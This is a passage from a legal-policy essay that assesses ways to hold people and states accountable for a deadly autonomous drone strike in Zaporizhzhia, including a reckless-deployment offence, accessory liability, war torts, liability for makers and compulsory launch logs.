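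The evidence is correspondingly simple: proof of the deaths, records of the strike, and wreckage or radar tracks that connect it to Russian forces. Finding a court to hear the case is harder. The European Court of Human Rights can't because Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention in September 2022. The International Court of Justice needs Russia's consent, which Russia has given only for disputes under certain treaties. Ukraine's Supreme Court has ruled that Russia has no immunity in Ukrainian courts for harm done in the war, but a family that wins there still has to find Russian property to collect from.

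A register of damage in The Hague accepts claims from relatives of the dead but only records them. In December 2025 more than thirty states signed a convention to create a commission that would decide such claims and set the amounts. Russia has not agreed to pay, so the relatives of Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy have a strong legal claim but no certain source of money.

### An offence of reckless deployment

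New criminal rules could apply to later launches but not to the July one, because courts may not convict people for conduct that was not a crime at the time. The simplest proposal follows from Ohlin's wish for a lesser offence than a war crime. A person would commit this offence by launching or approving an autonomous weapon while aware of a serious and unjustified risk that it would kill civilians.

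This offence would fill the gap that remains if the petrol station was a lawful target. Suppose the officer in charge knew that three earlier Molniyas had hit buildings. He would be guilty if he sent another over an apartment block, even if he wanted to hit only the fuel tanks. A crew that had never seen the test results would not be guilty. Minaiev's account would help the prosecution, since an army that flies an experimental weapon over an inhabited city to find its faults has accepted that some flights will go wrong. The officer would need a good reason for not testing it on an empty range.

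States would have to decide whether the offence requires a death. If it does, the same launch is either a serious crime or no crime, depending on whether people are sheltering by the wall. Road traffic law often punishes dangerous driving even when nobody is killed, and adds a heavier penalty if somebody dies. A similar structure would suit weapons, because the officer controls the risk he takes but not who is by the wall.

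An officer could still try to protect himself by not reading the test reports, so states could make it a separate, lesser offence to approve a launch without reading them.

### Scharf and Bazzy's adapted doctrines

Scharf and Bazzy wrote mainly about decision-support systems such as Lavender, but their two proposals can also apply to a drone. The first treats the system as a "digital subordinate". A commander must train subordinates, intervene to prevent violations and discipline offenders. In their version for AI, training becomes lawful design and proper testing, intervention becomes monitoring the system and being able to override it, and discipline falls on the people responsible. Scharf and Bazzy would hold commanders to a "should have known" standard.

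The duty to intervene fits the Zaporizhzhia strike well, because a commander who launches a drone with no radio link gives up any chance of overriding it. As with Buchan and Tsagourias's proposal, the difficulty is identifying a crime. If the crime was choosing a civilian petrol station as the target, the crew made that choice and ordinary command responsibility applies. The concept of a digital subordinate adds something only if the crash itself can count as a crime.

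Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, each in charge of a different layer of the system. A developer decides what a drone recognises but can't order a crew to stand down, and command responsibility has always required that kind of power.

Their second proposal, accessory liability, is more useful here. It draws on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, over an attack on the village of Bogoro. Prosecutors had charged him as a principal, but the judges convicted him as an accessory because he had knowingly made a significant contribution, including weapons, to the group that committed the crimes. The rule they applied covers contributions to a crime committed by a group with a common purpose, and it is enough that the contributor knows what the group intends. Such knowledge is easier to prove than an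 aim of helping the crime happen, which the ICC's rule on aiding requires.

An engineer who trained the Molniya to find propane tanks could therefore be guilty under present law if he knew the army meant to use it against civilian petrol stations. Prosecutors would need his instructions, his training images and his messages with the unit. Because the planners and the crew already form a group of people with a common purpose, the case would not require Scharf and Bazzy's concept of a "digital co-perpetrator".

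Scharf and Bazzy want to go further and convict people who knowingly rely on a system with foreseeable risks, even if no human had a criminal plan. The ICC probably can't do that under its present reading of intent. Scharf and Bazzy also expect accessory liability to remove the incentive to remain ignorant of how a system works. That seems doubtful, because accessory liability also depends on what a person knows.

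### War torts

In *War Torts*, Crootof proposed that states should pay for serious violations of the law of armed conflict by their autonomous weapons, without proof that anyone was at fault. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks by any weapon. The Zaporizhzhia families would still have to show that the strike broke the law under the first version, but only that a Russian weapon had killed their relatives under the second. Neither version would add much to what they can already claim, because the invasion was unlawful. The idea would matter more to a family like Zemari Ahmadi's in Kabul, where investigators found no violation and the United States owed nothing.

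States have accepted liability without fault for other dangerous technology. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground. A nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. But satellites rarely hit anyone, and a state at war could expect thousands of claims, many from its enemy's citizens.

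Critics fear that strict liability would deter lawful use, and they could be right if it covered only autonomous weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autonomous munition kills two civilians in every 100 attacks and artillery kills five against the same targets. If the state must pay $1 million for each death caused by the munition but nothing for those caused by artillery, it saves $2 million per 100 attacks by using artillery, and three more civilians die. Crootof's later version avoids this problem because the state pays for deaths caused by either weapon. It would still deter some lawful attacks, but mainly those whose military value is too small to justify the compensation.

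Strict liability also holds people responsible for bad luck, which is a strong objection to using it to imprison an officer. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict criminal liability, partly because the Rome Statute requires a guilty state of mind. Other scholars have suggested basing it on an ICTY doctrine under which members of a joint criminal plan are liable for further crimes that they could foresee. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine requires foreseeability, and that the tribunal for Cambodia refused to apply it. The objection is much weaker against a state, which can spread the cost of an accident across its taxpayers instead of leaving the family to bear all of it.

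### Liability for makers

Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticizes the Geneva text for assigning no responsibility to technology companies and wants them to be liable for the systems they build. This case involves at least two makers with very different roles. Nvidia made the computer, and a Russian developer whose identity is not public trained the software that was to choose the target.

Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the part was a Jetson Orin but denied selling the modules in Russia, according to The Insider. It admitted that resellers offer them widely and said it could not track each one. It told Gizmodo that it sells the modules to students, developers and start-ups and would act against any customer who broke American export controls. The computer apparently had no defect, so ordinary product liability would not help the families.

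A better claim would be that Nvidia should have done more once it knew where its products were going. Ukrainian intelligence found that a new Russian cruise missile contained a Jetson made in March 2025, well after the West had restricted exports to Russia. By November 2026, Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reported the modules in several types of weapon. A law might require the company to record serial numbers, audit its distributors and stop supplying those whose stock keeps turning up in wreckage. But Ukrainian authorities say about 60% of the foreign parts in Russian weapons come through China, where American courts have little power over resellers.

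Courts could therefore reach Nvidia far more easily than the Russian developer, although the developer had much more influence over what the drone did. Tighter limits on sales might slow production, but they would not make the drones Russia still built any safer. Drones with weaker computers might navigate worse and hit more apartment buildings.

### Compulsory logs

Investigators know about the targeting code largely because nobody encrypted it. Newspapers around the world have since reported the evidence, which gives Russia a good reason to encrypt the next version. Compulsory logs would make investigators less dependent on chance, but armies will resist carrying a readable record into enemy territory, and an explosion may destroy the record anyway.

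The most valuable record is one that the unit makes before launch and keeps at headquarters. It would list the officer who approved the flight, the target, the permitted area and time, the software version and any known faults. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once a drone flies without a link, it may be impossible to verify what it detected. A launch record can't solve that problem, but it can prove what people decided beforehand. Scharf and Bazzy warn that a system may have changed by the time experts examine it, so the unit should also keep a copy of the software as it was at launch.

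Officers might alter the records after a bad strike. To guard against this, the army could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. The outside body would learn nothing about the target, but investigators could later check whether the file was the original. Someone would still need the power to demand the file, and Russia would presumably refuse to hand it over.

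The table judges the proposals as if they had been in force on 6 July.

| Proposal | Does it reach someone here? | Does it keep authority and answerability together? | Does it make the next weapon safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless deployment | Yes, if the crew or its superiors knew of earlier failures | Yes, the person who approves the launch answers for it | Probably, because officers would want better tests |
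| Digital subordinates (Scharf and Bazzy) | Only if a machine's accident counts as a crime | Yes for officers, no for developers treated as commanders | Probably, because officers would prefer weapons they can stop |
| Accessory liability (Scharf and Bazzy) | Yes, engineers and planners who knew of a criminal plan | Yes, each answers for a personal contribution | Slightly, since it deters knowing help more than poor design |
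| War torts | Yes, the Russian state | Partly, because the state may pay without questioning any officer | Yes, if the cost falls on the ministry that buys the weapons |
| Liability for makers | Possibly Nvidia, but probably not the Russian developer | Yes for the developer, poorly for Nvidia | Yes if it reaches the developer, little if it reaches only Nvidia |
| Compulsory logs | Nobody directly, but they identify who approved the flight | Yes | Yes, if engineers and superiors use them |

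A reckless deployment offence combined with logs does best on these tests, because the offence targets the person who decides to launch and the log would show what that person knew. Neither compensates the families, who would still need a claim against the state.

Most of these rules bind only the states that accept them, and Russia has just resisted much weaker language in Geneva. The partial exceptions are criminal laws that Ukraine can enforce against Russians it captures or tries in absentia, and duties that Western governments can impose on their own chip makers. Ukraine could also adopt the logs for its own forces. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine was testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza, with no deaths reported so far. Ukraine would be accepting a burden that Russia had refused, but its commanders would have a record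 of what went wrong when one of those drones missed.
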